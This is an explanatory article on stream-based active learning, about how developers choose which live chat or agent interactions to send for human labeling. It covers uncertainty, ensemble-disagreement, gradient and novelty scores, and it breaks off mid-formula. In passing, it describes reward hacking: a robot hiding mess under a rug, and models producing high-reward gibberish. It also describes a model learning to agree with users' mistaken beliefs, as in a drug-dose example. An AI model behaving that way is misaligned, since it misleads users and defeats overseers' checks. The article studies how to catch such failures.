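# Stream-based active learning: choosing which live AI interactions to label

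## What does it mean to choose labels from a stream of interactions?

Active learning is a branch of machine learning in which an algorithm picks the examples that people will label. In stream-based active learning, the examples arrive one after another, and the algorithm decides as each one arrives whether labeling it is worth the effort. The method's inventors developed it around 1990 with problems such as speech recognition in mind. A newer use is in AI systems that already serve the public. A chat assistant or a coding agent handles far more conversations and tasks than people can read, so its developers want to read the ones that will do most to improve the next version.

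### The labeling loop

An *interaction* is one exchange in which a user asks the assistant something and gets an answer, or a whole task episode if the assistant is an agent. The *selector*, a rule that runs alongside the assistant, gives each interaction an *informativeness score*, which estimates how useful a label would be. The selector then either requests a label, which is called making a *query*, or lets the interaction pass unlabeled. Its choice depends on the score and on how much remains of the *labeling budget*, the number of labels the developers can buy in a given period.

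A *label* is a trusted judgment of the interaction. It can be a verdict ("acceptable", "harmful"), a score, or a choice between two responses, and it may arrive minutes or days later. The developers add it to the training data and retrain the model from time to time. They usually have to update the selector too, since a label that would have improved the old model may not improve the new one. *Selective Sampling Using the Query by Committee Algorithm* (Freund, Seung and colleagues, 1997) describes an algorithm that queries most examples at first, then discards most new ones as its predictions improve.

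Take an imaginary service with 100,000 interactions a day, of which 200 are bad (the assistant gave dangerous instructions, say, or deleted a file that it should have left alone). The budget is 500 labels a day. If the developers spend it on interactions drawn uniformly at random, each interaction has a 0.5% chance of getting a label, and the labels turn up 200 × 0.005 = 1 bad interaction a day on average. On about 37% of days they turn up none. A perfect selector would catch all 200 and have 300 labels left over. So on this measure the most that any selector can gain over random labeling is a factor of 200, and a real one will land somewhere below that. (Catching bad interactions isn't the only use of a label. An acceptable answer that the model nearly got wrong may be just as good for training.)

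### Why labels are expensive

Buying many more labels is hard because labeling takes so much time. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, estimate that 100,000 judgments of which of two summaries is better, at five minutes each, would take over four years of full-time work. The imaginary service produces 100,000 interactions every day. At five minutes each, even its 500 labels would take about 42 hours, roughly a working day for five people.

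Hurrying the labelers is a poor solution. Gleave and Irving report that in an earlier project, Ziegler and colleagues collected 60,000 comparisons between article summaries, but the resulting model copied each article's opening sentences. Ziegler's team attributed this to time pressure, which led labelers to prefer copied sentences because they could quickly recognize them as accurate.

The judgments developers most want may also take much longer than five minutes. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) imagine a robot that cleans offices. The ideal label would be how happy the user would be with the result after examining it for a few hours. Nobody can supply that for every training example, so training has to rely on signals that are easier to obtain, such as whether any dirt is visible, and a robot that hides the mess under a rug does well on those. The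 survey *AI Alignment* (2023) adds that some work, such as summaries of whole books or complex code, is difficult for people to evaluate.

### Comparisons and reward models

People often find it easier to choose between two responses than to write a good one. A *preference comparison* is a label that records which of two responses to the same prompt is better. Developers use many such labels to train a *reward model*, which takes a response and outputs a number, called its reward, meant to predict how people would rate the response. Gleave and Irving built theirs by replacing the final layer of a pretrained language model with one that outputs a single number, and then training the whole network on human comparisons.

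The usual link between rewards and choices is the Bradley-Terry formula, which carries the names of two statisticians. If the reward model gives responses A and B the rewards r(A) and r(B), the predicted probability that a person prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

Equal rewards give a 50% chance that A is preferred. The chance is 73% if A's reward is 1 point higher and 95% if it is 3 points higher. Only the difference between the rewards matters, so adding ten points to every reward changes no prediction.

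Training adjusts the rewards to make people's choices as probable as possible, usually by minimizing −log P, where P is the probability the model gave to the response they picked. Each label then pushes on the difference in rewards with a strength of 1 − P. If the model gave A a 95% chance, the strength is 0.05 if the labeler picks A and 0.95 if the labeler picks the other response. If the model gave each response a 50% chance, the strength is 0.5 for either choice. Labels that cost the same can therefore differ nearly twentyfold in their immediate effect on the model. However, the selector must decide whether to request a label before anyone knows which response the labeler will pick.

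A finished reward model scores responses in place of a human judge. Developers use reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) to push a language model toward high-scoring responses, and this also leads the model to responses that the reward model wrongly scores highly. Gleave and Irving mention language models that ended up producing gibberish with high reward scores. Gaps in the labels can therefore do more harm than the reward model's average accuracy would suggest.

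### Two kinds of uncertainty

A prediction of 50% can arise for two quite different reasons, and only one of them justifies buying a label.

*Aleatoric uncertainty* comes from randomness in the labels themselves. Watching a thousand tosses of a fair coin doesn't make a person better at predicting the next one. Similarly, when two summaries are equally good, labelers will disagree about which is better, and another hundred labels will only confirm that they disagree.

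*Epistemic uncertainty* comes from lack of data. A traveler who doesn't know when the last bus leaves has this kind of uncertainty, and can resolve it by checking the timetable. A reward model might have it about answers to a legal question in a language that hardly appears in its training data. Labelers may agree completely on which answer is better, and a few labels would greatly reduce the model's uncertainty.

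A single reward model outputs the same 50% for the tied summaries and for the legal question, so a selector that only looks for predictions near 50% can use up its labeling budget on examples whose labels are essentially random. One common way to tell the two cases apart is to train several models for the same task, called an *ensemble*, and treat their disagreement as a sign of epistemic uncertainty. How well this works has to be tested.

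### Streams, stored pools and invented inputs

The same scores can be used in settings that give the learner quite different access to examples. Hino (2020), in *Active Learning*, defines the stream setting as one in which the learner discards any example it doesn't query. In pool-based active learning, the algorithm has a large stored set of unlabeled examples and can rank all of them, take the best, retrain and rank again. Most research has used pools. A stream is harder because some of the examples to compare against haven't arrived yet. Cacciarelli and Kulahci (2023), in *Active learning for data streams*, liken this to the secretary problem, in which a manager must accept or reject each applicant at the interview, before seeing the rest.

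The distinction is less sharp for a chat service than these definitions suggest. Text takes little space to store, so a developer can keep a day's conversations and pick the best 500 overnight. Cacciarelli and Kulahci count selection from such windows as a form of stream-based learning, and it is probably the sensible choice when delay does little harm. An immediate decision is useful when the information needed for a label may soon be lost. The user may be the only person who can say whether the answer helped, and developers have to ask before the user leaves. An agent's files and web pages change, so a labeler may be unable to reconstruct the next day what the agent faced. Privacy rules may forbid keeping the conversation at all. However developers store conversations, requests also change over time, so a pool that they gathered last month contains none of the kinds of requests that users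 started making this week.

In a third arrangement, called membership query synthesis, the algorithm invents inputs for people to label instead of choosing real examples. This lets it ask about any possible input, including ones that people cannot label. Freund and colleagues recount that Baum and Lang tried it in 1992 on a network for handwritten characters, and many of the images the algorithm composed were blends of real characters with no recognizable character in them. The algorithm had calculated that labels for these images would be informative, but people could not provide them. Inputs from a stream are real, and they also show which inputs are common, which an algorithm that invents its own cannot learn. However, a stream contains only the failures that users have already run into, whereas invented prompts could in principle expose a failure before release.

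### Where the method came from

The stream setting goes back to *Training Connectionist Networks with Queries and Selective Sampling* (1990), by Atlas, Cohn and colleagues at the University of Washington. They noted that drawing an example often takes almost no effort, while classifying it correctly takes a lot. They defined a *region of uncertainty*, the set of inputs on which two classifiers can still disagree even though both fit every label so far. A label from outside this region doesn't narrow the choice of classifier. If the region holds a share α of all inputs, labeling one example from inside it is about as useful as labeling 1/α random ones, or about fifty when α = 2%.

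In their practical test, the network had to tell secure configurations of an electric power system from those that risked overload and brown-out. With 3,000 random examples, its error was 0.86%. With 1,500 random examples followed by 1,500 from an estimated region of uncertainty, the error was 0.56%, about a third lower for the same number of labels. This improvement is far less than fiftyfold, and it comes from one comparison on one problem.

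Cohn, Atlas and Ladner (1994) developed the idea more fully in *Improving Generalization with Active Learning*. Learning theory had treated drawing a labeled example as a single step, and they split it into drawing an input and then deciding whether to label it. They also showed that a selector can fail if it queries only where the network's own output is borderline. In their demonstration, the inputs to be recognized formed two separate patches, and the initial random sample missed one of them. Ten rounds of querying refined the edge of the known patch but never found the other, because the network's output there was firmly and wrongly negative. A deployed system can fail in the same way. If no early label covers some type of bad interaction, the model may give it a confident score, and the selector will skip it. To address this, Cohn and colleagues trained two networks on the same labels,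 one drawing the patches as narrowly as the labels allowed and the other as broadly, and queried where the two disagreed.

Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky, in *Query by committee* (1992), made disagreement the general principle for choosing queries. They train a committee of models on the same data and query the input on which the models disagree most. Freund and colleagues analyzed a version for streams with a committee of two. For each arriving input, the algorithm draws two classifiers at random from those that fit all labels so far. It requests the label only if the two disagree, then rules out every classifier that the label contradicts. It stops after a long enough run of agreement.

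Freund and colleagues and Cohn and colleagues both assumed noise-free labels, and therefore no aleatoric uncertainty. Human preferences are noisy, so it's fair to doubt how much of the early promise carries over to them. Researchers have still applied active learning to preferences. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), for example, Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained agents for Atari games and simulated robots on human choices between pairs of short behavior clips. They used an ensemble to select the pairs. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the agents' interactions.

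### Why alignment researchers care

Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. Amodei and colleagues listed the shortage of trusted judgments among its concrete problems and called it *scalable oversight*. They proposed studying it with agents that see their reward on only a small fraction of episodes but must do well on all of them. They found the active version most interesting, where the agent requests the reward wherever it would be most useful. The term has since shifted, and *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) uses it for the supervision of models whose capabilities or knowledge exceed the supervisor's. Choosing interactions well does little for that newer problem, because it requires a judge who can tell good from bad in the interactions chosen.

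The argument for labeling live traffic is that training data can leave a model's goal undetermined. Suppose nearly everyone who talked to an assistant during training already had correct beliefs. "Agree with the user" and "tell the user the truth" would have earned the same labels, so more training on those labels could not distinguish the two goals. After release, some users have mistaken beliefs, and the two goals lead to different answers. These interactions show which goal the model learned, so the proposed remedy is to label some of them and retrain.

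Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the 2016 paper, argues in *low stakes alignment* that when the inputs change, the system may behave poorly for a while but will eventually adapt if it keeps being retrained on the new data. If individual decisions are low stakes, the total harm done while it adapts is small. He compares this to an online regret bound, a guarantee from learning theory that a learner's total loss over a long sequence won't be much greater than that of the best fixed choice in hindsight. He notes that one can usually prove little of interest for neural networks.

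The condition about stakes matters most. However often the model is retrained, it has learned only from past inputs when it acts on the next one, and any error it makes then happens in real use. An assistant that gives mediocre recipes for a week satisfies the condition, but an agent with the authority to move large sums of money may not. The textbook regret bound also requires feedback on every decision, while the imaginary service gets it on one in 200.

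At that ratio, random labeling gives each occurrence of a failure a 0.5% chance of getting a label, so on average it takes 200 occurrences before anyone judges one. The time this takes depends on how often the failure occurs. On average, a failure that occurs 200 times a day is first labeled after about a day, and one that occurs twice a day after about 100 days. If a selector could raise the chance of a query for such interactions to 10%, the average would drop to ten occurrences, but it would have to do so from the score alone, before any label exists.

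## How does a system judge which label would teach it most?

A selector must estimate a label's value before requesting it, using the model's predictions and internal representation of the input. *A Survey of Active Learning for Natural Language Processing* (Zhang, Strubell and Hovy, 2022) catalogues dozens of ways to do this. Four families of informativeness score matter most here. They favor interactions where the model is unsure, where several models disagree, where a label would change the model a lot, or where the input is unlike anything labeled so far.

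The families often pick different interactions to label. Suppose the developers can afford one label and have four interactions to choose from. In each, the assistant has written two responses, and the label would record which one a labeler prefers. Each of the five reward models in an ensemble predicts the probability p that a labeler will prefer the first response.

- Interaction A: all five models predict 0.5.
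- Interaction B: the models predict 0.1, 0.9, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.5.
- Interaction C: all five predict 0.95, and the input resembles many that people have already labeled.
- Interaction D: all five predict 0.95, but the input resembles nothing that people have labeled.

### Uncertainty sampling

The simplest and most common approach is to query the interactions whose labels the model is least able to predict. There are three standard formulas. If y₁ is the label the model considers most probable and y₂ the runner-up, they are

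$$\text{least confidence} = 1 - P(y_1)$$

$$\text{margin} = P(y_1) - P(y_2)$$

$$\text{entropy} = -\sum_y P(y)\,\log P(y)$$

The selector selects interactions with a high least-confidence score, high entropy, or a low margin. With only two possible labels, as in a preference comparison, all three measures rank interactions in the same order, because each depends only on how far p is from 0.5.

With three or more labels, margin, least confidence and entropy can rank interactions differently. Suppose the possible labels are "acceptable", "harmful" and "unclear", and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 for one interaction, and 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 for another. Margin selects the first interaction, because the gap between its top two probabilities is smaller (0 against 0.1). Least confidence selects the second, which has the higher score (0.6 against 0.5), and so does entropy (1.09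 against 0.69, using natural logarithms). Margin uses only the two highest probabilities, which is fine if the developers mainly want to separate those two labels.

These scores take almost no extra computing for a reward model, which already computes the probabilities. A chat assistant's answers are harder to score because nobody can list every possible answer with its probability. A selector can instead use the probability the model gave to each token (a word or word fragment) as it wrote the answer, or the model's *stated confidence*, which is its reply when asked how confident it is. The selector can also generate several answers to the same prompt and measure how well they agree, but ten answers take about ten times as much computing as one.

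In the example, the average prediction is 0.5 for both A and B, so both have an entropy of 0.69, compared with 0.20 for C and D. Uncertainty sampling therefore ranks A and B equally, even if A is a pair of equally good summaries whose label is random.

### Ensemble disagreement

An ensemble can separate A from B because its members agree about A and disagree about B. The crudest measure of disagreement is *vote entropy*. Each member votes for the label to which it assigns the highest probability, and the score is the entropy of the vote shares. This score doesn't reflect how confident each member is. A three-to-two split gets the same score whether the members' predictions are 0.51 and 0.49 or 0.99 and 0.01. For interaction A, where all the predictions are close to 0.5, tiny differences between members could split the vote evenly even though the members nearly agree.

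The variance of the predicted preference avoids this problem. For K members with predictions p₁ to p_K and average p̄, it is

$$\text{variance} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(p_k - \bar p)^2$$

It comes to 0.1 for B and zero for the other three.

A third measure, *mutual information*, compares the uncertainty of the ensemble as a whole with the uncertainty of its members. Hino credits its use in active learning to Houlsby and colleagues, who called the method Bayesian active learning by disagreement in 2011. If H(p) is the entropy of a prediction p, the score is

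$$I = H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} H(p_k)$$

The first term is the total uncertainty. The second is the average uncertainty that remains if we treat each member's predicted probabilities as correct, and it is an estimate of the aleatoric part. The difference is the epistemic part. For A, both terms are 0.69, so the score is zero. For B, the score is 0.69 − 0.47 = 0.22. A two-way label can score at most 0.69, so B's label should provide about a third of the information that one comparison can.

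Reward models make this split fairly natural. *RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for reward models that estimate their own uncertainty, adopts the usual Bradley-Terry assumption that each response has one fixed true reward and that randomness enters only when a labeler picks between responses. It therefore treats any uncertainty about the reward itself as epistemic. The assumption is convenient, but it may not hold when labelers want different things.

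Members can also agree that one response is better but disagree about how much better. If five members put the difference in rewards at 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7 points, the variance of the difference is 2, but their predicted preferences all lie between 0.95 and 1, with a variance of about 0.0003. A comparison label would do little to settle this disagreement, which could still matter later, when reinforcement learning pushes the assistant toward the highest reward.

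Disagreement takes more computing to measure than uncertainty. Five separate models need five times the memory of one model and five times the computing per interaction. A more efficient design uses one large network with several output layers, called heads, which all read the same internal representation. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) describes an ensemble of this kind that takes up 9.34 GB and outputs every member's reward in a single pass. Five full copies of the network would need about 47 GB. The heads have only 20,480 trainable parameters in total, but they still disagreed on test data, and this appeared to reflect real differences in what they had learned.

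However, if the shared network represents an honest answer and a flattering one almost identically, no head can distinguish them, so the heads can't disagree about which is better. Separate models could in principle represent the answers differently, though models that start from the same pretrained network may not differ much either. Gleave and Irving tested an ensemble for choosing comparisons, and a Google DeepMind team later tested one with 100 members.

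Entropy can still be useful when an ensemble is available. *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (2025) covers reward models that score each step of a solution instead of the finished answer. In its experiments, entropy and ensemble variance complemented each other as criteria for choosing what to label.

### Expected model change

Another approach is to estimate how far a label would move the model's parameters. Training updates the parameters using the *gradient*, the direction and rate at which the loss changes as the parameters change. A longer gradient means a bigger update. *Expected gradient length* is the gradient's average length over the possible labels. For preference comparisons, the formula is short enough to derive in full.

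Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of features. The features φ are the numbers that the network computes just before its final layer, and w holds the final layer's weights, so a response has the reward w·φ. Let d be the first response's features minus the second's. The Bradley-Terry formula then gives

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-w \cdot d}}$$

The loss is −log p if the labeler picks the first response and −log(1 − p) otherwise. Differentiating with respect to w gives

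$$\nabla_w = -(1-p)\,d \quad \text{(first response picked)}, \qquad \nabla_w = p\,d \quad \text{(second response picked)}$$

These gradients have lengths (1 − p)‖d‖ and p‖d‖, where ‖d‖ is the length, or norm, of d. The selector doesn't know which label will arrive, so it weights each length by the model's own probability for that label:

$$\text{EGL} = p\,(1-p)\|d\| + (1-p)\,p\,\|d\| = 2p(1-p)\|d\|$$

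The factor 2p(1 − p) is another measure of uncertainty and peaks at p = 0.5. The norm adds a measure of how differently the network represents the two responses. In the example, let ‖d‖ be 1 for A, B and C and 6 for D. Using the ensemble's average prediction, A and B each score 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. C scores 2 × 0.95 × 0.05 × 1 = 0.095. D has the highest score, 0.57, which is six times C's.

Some researchers use the squared length instead. The average is then p(1 − p)‖d‖², which gives 0.25 for A and 1.71 for D. D's score was 14% higher than A's and is now almost seven times as high, so the choice between length and squared length can decide how much of the budget goes to unusual inputs. *Unifying Approaches in Active Learning and Active Sampling via Fisher Information* (2022) gives an approximate upper bound on the expected information gain from a label, equal to half the expected squared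 length plus a constant. A long expected gradient therefore allows a large gain but doesn't guarantee one.

A score based only on the final layer can be computed from the features and the prediction. A score that covers the whole network replaces ‖d‖ with the norm of the gradient of the reward difference. This requires one backward pass per pair, the computation that training uses to obtain gradients, which takes roughly twice as much compute as a prediction. For text classification, Zhang and colleagues mention a variant that takes less compute and uses only the gradients of the word embeddings, the numbers that represent each word at the network's input.

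A label can produce a long gradient without improving the model. With direction included, the average gradient is p × [−(1 − p)d] + (1 − p) × pd = 0, so if the model's probabilities are right, the possible updates cancel out over many labels. For the equally good summaries in A, labels would push the weights back and forth indefinitely, yet A scores as high as any pair with the same norm can. A garbled or enormously long response may also have extreme features and be chosen for labeling only because they increase the norm.

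*Expected error reduction* is closer to what developers want, because it picks the example whose label would most reduce future errors if added to the training data. Zhang and colleagues note that this requires retraining the model for each candidate, which is impractical for a large language model. Some researchers instead train a small second model to predict the main model's loss on each input, and request labels for inputs with high predicted loss.

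### Novelty detection

Novelty scores ignore the prediction and ask how far an input lies from those that people have already labeled. The selector feeds the interaction through a network and takes its internal representation z, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers. One common measure, which Cacciarelli and Kulahci give as an example, is the *Mahalanobis distance*:

$$D(z) = \sqrt{(z-\mu)^\top\, \Sigma^{-1}\, (z-\mu)}$$

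Here μ is the average representation of the labeled examples, and Σ is their covariance matrix, which measures how widely they spread in each direction. Dividing by the spread makes a step count for more in directions where the examples vary less. If labeled examples typically vary by 1 unit along one direction and by 0.1 along another, moving 1 unit from the average gives a distance of 1 in the first direction and 10 in the second.

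The average can be misleading when the labeled examples form separate clusters. If half the examples are about cooking and half about programming, the average lies between the two, and a strange input that falls there gets a distance close to zero. Measuring the distance to the nearest few labeled examples avoids this. Zhang and colleagues' survey also describes training a classifier to tell labeled examples from unlabeled ones, then querying the inputs it most confidently classifies as unlabeled.

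None of these formulas contains p, so the selector can use them before the model has learned to predict any labels, and an overconfident prediction can't lower the score. D is an obvious choice even though all five members predict 0.95.

Once the representation exists, the score takes little computation. With 4,096 numbers, a Mahalanobis distance takes about 17 million multiplications, whereas a large language model performs billions for every token. But without simplifying assumptions, the formula only works if the covariance matrix is estimated from more than 4,096 labeled examples. The imaginary service, at 500 labels a day, would reach that number on its ninth day.

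A strange input may be junk, such as a corrupted file or random keystrokes, and a label for it would teach the model little about other interactions. To avoid outliers, some selectors instead prefer inputs from *dense* regions, where many unlabeled examples lie close together. An input can be in a dense region and still be unlike anything labeled so far. For example, if a thousand users start asking about a new tax form, their requests may be far from every labeled example but close to one another, so a single label could help with all of them.

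### Comparing the scores

In the table, typical labeled comparisons have a feature norm of about 1, so the norm itself serves as a simple novelty score.

| Interaction | Predictions | Entropy | Variance | Mutual information | Expected gradient length | Novelty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | all 0.5 | **0.69** | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| B | 0.1, 0.9, 0.2, 0.8, 0.5 | **0.69** | **0.1** | **0.22** | 0.5 | 1 |
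| C | all 0.95 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0.095 | 1 |
| D | all 0.95 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | **0.57** | **6** |

A small drop in D's norm would end its lead under expected gradient length. With a norm of 5 instead of 6, D would score 0.475, below both A and B.

The ensemble's agreement about D is also a little odd. For a linear reward model, uncertainty about the weights should make the spread in predicted reward differences grow in proportion to ‖d‖. Members that disagree slightly about a typical pair should disagree six times as much about a pair six times as far out in the same direction. Real ensemble members often share a pretrained network and training labels, so they can extrapolate in the same way and agree without good evidence. This is the main argument for adding a novelty score to an ensemble.

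Selectors can combine scores by adding or multiplying them, and the mix can change over time. Zhang and colleagues describe a method that starts with density and switches to uncertainty later, because a model's uncertainty is not very informative when it has seen few labels. A sensible combination of disagreement and novelty would choose B and D but not A, and no combination of these scores would choose C.

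### Confident errors on familiar inputs

Skipping C is the right choice if the model's prediction is correct. But if labelers actually prefer the second response, the label would produce a gradient of length 0.95, almost twice what A or B can produce. The expected gradient length is only 0.095 because the formula uses the model's own estimate of 5% for the chance of that outcome. If predictions like this one were wrong 40% of the time, the true average length would be 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.41, more than four times the expected length.

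The other scores are also low, because the prediction is far from 0.5, the members agree, and the input looks familiar. All four scores are low whenever a model is confidently wrong about familiar-looking inputs. However large the labeling budget is, these errors go unlabeled if enough higher-scoring interactions arrive to use it up.

This would be most worrying for a model that has learned the wrong goal, such as agreeing with users instead of telling them the truth. If agreement is easier to learn, all five members of an ensemble may learn it. Later, a user writes in with a mistaken belief about a drug dose. The message resembles thousands of earlier ones, and all five members score the agreeable answer at 0.95. The selector therefore doesn't request a label, even though the two goals call for different answers here.

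The scores might catch it. Some members of the ensemble might happen to learn truthfulness, and its members would then disagree. The network might also represent users' mistakes distinctly enough for the input to look new. Training members to differ, as Cohn and colleagues did with their narrow and broad networks, should improve the odds, but an ordinary ensemble guarantees neither outcome.

Some safety proposals assume that this problem doesn't occur. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) presents a method that lowers an agent's estimate of an action's value when the models in an ensemble, or the human annotators, disagree about it. The method explicitly assumes that uncertainty limits how wrong the reward can be. This assumption fails for interaction C whenever the prediction is wrong.

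Confident errors are common in language models, at least on factual questions. *HACK* (2025) examines cases where a model gives a false answer despite having the relevant knowledge. Models were highly certain in between 9% and 43% of these cases, depending on the model, the prompt and the measure of certainty. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) adds that the same confident errors recur across different settings, so they aren't just due to chance in generating the answer. Neither paper studies wrongly learned goals, and for those the argument above is still mostly theoretical.

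The way developers train and grade models may be part of the cause. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that most evaluations reward guessing over admitting uncertainty, as an exam does when a blank answer earns nothing. A model optimized for such tests learns to guess. If so, a selector that looks for signs of doubt in a model's sentences will find fewer than it should.

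### How well the scores predict errors

Most recent studies test whether a score predicts errors, which is easier to measure than whether labels chosen with it improve the model. They usually report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen error gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen correct answer. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means every error scores higher than every correct answer.

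A rough calculation shows what these numbers would mean for the imaginary service, with its 200 bad interactions among 100,000 and its budget of 500 labels. Assume that the scores of good and bad interactions follow two bell curves of equal width. Labeling the 500 highest scores would then find about 3 bad interactions a day at an AUROC of 0.60, about 5 at 0.67 and about 26 at 0.85, compared with 1 for random labeling. So even a weak score helps, but most of the benefit comes at the upper end. (The assumption matters a lot here. The budget reaches only the top 0.5% of scores, while AUROC reflects the whole ranking.)

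Ensembles of preference models are in the lower part of this range. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) reports a test of a five-member ensemble, with an artificial judge in place of human labelers. Accuracy fell steadily as ensemble variance rose, from 92.0% in the tenth of comparisons with the least disagreement to 59.4% in the tenth with the most. The AUROC was 0.670. Disagreement clearly helps identify likely errors, but the ensemble was still wrong on 8% of the comparisons where its members agreed most.

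A selector that queries everything above a fixed threshold has a further problem, because the right threshold depends on the traffic. *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 uncertainty methods on two small models, Llama-3-8B and GPT-4o-mini. It set thresholds to catch a chosen share of errors and measured how far the actual share was from that target. One method is to ask the model whether its own answer is true. On trivia questions with Llama-3-8B, this method missed the target by an average of 3.5 percentage points when the threshold was set using other trivia questions, and by 25.5 points when it was set using math problems. For a method that compares the meanings of several sampled answers, the average miss rose only from 3.5 to 7.3 points. Typos and earlier chat messages did little harm to most methods, and averaging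 several scores often helped.

### Long responses

Short factual answers are easier to score than long ones. A long response may contain forty correct statements and one dangerous one, and a single score has to cover them all. Bakman and colleagues found that methods built for short answers could be adapted to long ones but worked less well on them.

Length also distorts the scores. If a model gives every token a probability of 0.99, a 20-token answer has a total probability of 82% and a 500-token answer has a total probability of 0.7%. A selector using the total would choose long answers almost regardless of content. Averaging over tokens removes this effect, but it can hide one low-probability token among hundreds of high-probability ones. Zhang and colleagues cite an older argument that length shouldn't be corrected for at all, because longer examples may contain more information. Longer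 examples also take longer to read, so choosing them yields fewer labels if labelers' hours are limited.

The distortion can make a score look better than it is. In the experiments of *U-Space* (2026), the length of a model's reasoning alone predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.686. That nearly matched a trained uncertainty method at 0.688. Once the researchers controlled for length, it fell to 0.524, and several other scores dropped too. The paper's own method lost only 1.8 points, so some signal remains beyond length. Developers could start evaluating their selector by comparing it with a simple word count.

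*Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) tested more than 50 models on tasks such as multiplying matrices, where a program can check every number in a long answer. For many models, uncertainty scores separated correct numbers from incorrect ones within a single response with an AUROC between 0.45 and 0.7, often little better than chance. Scores for whole lines worked better than scores for single items, which suggests that a selector may be able to find a doubtful passage for a labeler even if it can't point to the error.

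Amit and colleagues also compared models with and without step-by-step reasoning. Reasoning made the answers much more accurate but lowered the AUROC by 23.3%, meaning the scores were worse at finding the errors that remained. This is a problem for selectors because the strongest current models rely heavily on reasoning.

Comparing several sampled answers seems to be more reliable than looking at individual tokens. For models that handle both images and text, *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.74 for one such method on long answers, where token-based scores performed less well, probably because any one token has very little effect on whether a long answer is correct. The drawback is that the model must generate every long answer several times.

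### Agent tasks

Uncertainty is harder to judge in agents, because their errors build on each other and they take in information from outside the model. In *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents*, Oh, Park and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-4.1 and Kimi-K2.5 as agents on simulated customer-service tasks in retail and telecom. They tested whether token probabilities, entropy or stated confidence, each averaged over an episode, could predict whether the episode had failed. The AUROCs ranged from 0.468 to 0.685. They also point out that most leading models don't give outside users consistent access to token probabilities. This is less of an obstacle for the companies that run those models, because they can record the probabilities themselves.

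The timing of the score makes a large difference. *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested five open-weight models that searched the web for answers to difficult questions and stated their confidence after every step. Confidence at the last step predicted failure with an average AUROC of 0.85. Halfway through, no score had an AUROC above 0.60, and 90% of the way through, all were still below 0.70. Li and colleagues attribute this to agents changing course. On one of the three question sets, agents abandoned at least one line of search in 87% of attempts, so their early confidence was often about a plan they later dropped.

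For labeling, waiting until the end of an episode to score it is usually acceptable, because the selector is choosing episodes to learn from and doesn't have to stop the agent. Developers must save the files and web pages from every episode until the score is available. A score that arrives at the end also can't help decide whether to interrupt the episode and ask the user.

Averaging may explain part of the gap between 0.85 and Oh and colleagues' results, since Li and colleagues found that last-step confidence beat averages over the whole attempt. The tasks also differ. A research question has one correct answer that the agent can check against its sources, while a customer-service agent has to interpret what a customer wants and change the right records.

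Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, are more pessimistic about stated confidence. In their experiments with four models and up to 50 steps, stated confidence didn't consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number. They also show that accurate confidence at each step isn't enough to predict how often the whole episode will be free of errors. For example, an agent might be right 90% of the time at each of ten steps and report 90% confidence at each one. If its errors are independent, it gets through all ten steps without an error 35% of the time. If they always occur together, it does so 90% of the time, even though it reports the same confidence at each step.

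Trouble may be easier to spot in an agent's actions than in its confidence. *From Sequence to Structure* (2026) reports that token probabilities and stated confidence both failed to predict failure on long tasks, while the most suspicious step in a failed attempt typically involved repetition and a lack of progress. This evidence is somewhat circular, because the researchers used their own anomaly score to decide which step was most suspicious. Still, detecting repeated actions takes little compute and doesn't depend on the model's confidence. It would miss an agent that efficiently completes the wrong task.

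## How is the decision made before the next interaction is seen?

An informativeness score only ranks interactions, so the selector also needs a rule for deciding whether to label the current interaction or save the label for a more informative one that may arrive later. With 500 labels for 100,000 interactions, the imaginary service can label only 1 in every 200.

### Thresholds and budget pacing

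The simplest rule is to query every interaction that scores above a fixed threshold τ. Developers can set τ from past traffic, for instance at the score that 500 of yesterday's interactions exceeded. This works as long as today's scores are distributed like yesterday's.

A small shift in the scores can greatly change how many interactions exceed the threshold, because the threshold is far out in the tail. If yesterday's scores followed a bell curve, the threshold for the top 0.5% is 2.58 standard deviations above the average. If today's average is 0.3 standard deviations higher, about 1,140 interactions exceed the threshold, and with steady traffic the budget runs out around 10:30 in the morning. If the average is 0.3 lower, the service collects only about 200 labels and leaves the other 300 in its budget unused.

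In *Combining Self-labeling with Selective Sampling*, Kozal and Woźniak (2023) compared nine selectors on streams made from eight datasets, such as firewall logs and bank-marketing records. They found that the threshold mattered more than any other setting and tuned it separately for each method. Even with this tuning, selectors that requested a label whenever the model's confidence fell below a fixed or variable threshold did worst on the four larger datasets. On the firewall logs, random selection matched or beat every other selector, probably because the task was easy.

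An adaptive threshold corrects itself. Let ρ be the share of interactions the developers can afford to label (0.005 here), and let q be 1 if the selector queries an interaction and 0 if it doesn't. After each interaction, the selector updates the threshold:

$$\tau \leftarrow \tau + \eta\,(q - \rho)$$

With a step size η of 0.1, each query raises the threshold by about 0.1 and each skipped interaction lowers it by 0.0005. Adding up the updates over T interactions gives the total spending:

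$$\text{queries} = \rho T + \frac{\tau_{\text{end}} - \tau_{\text{start}}}{\eta}$$

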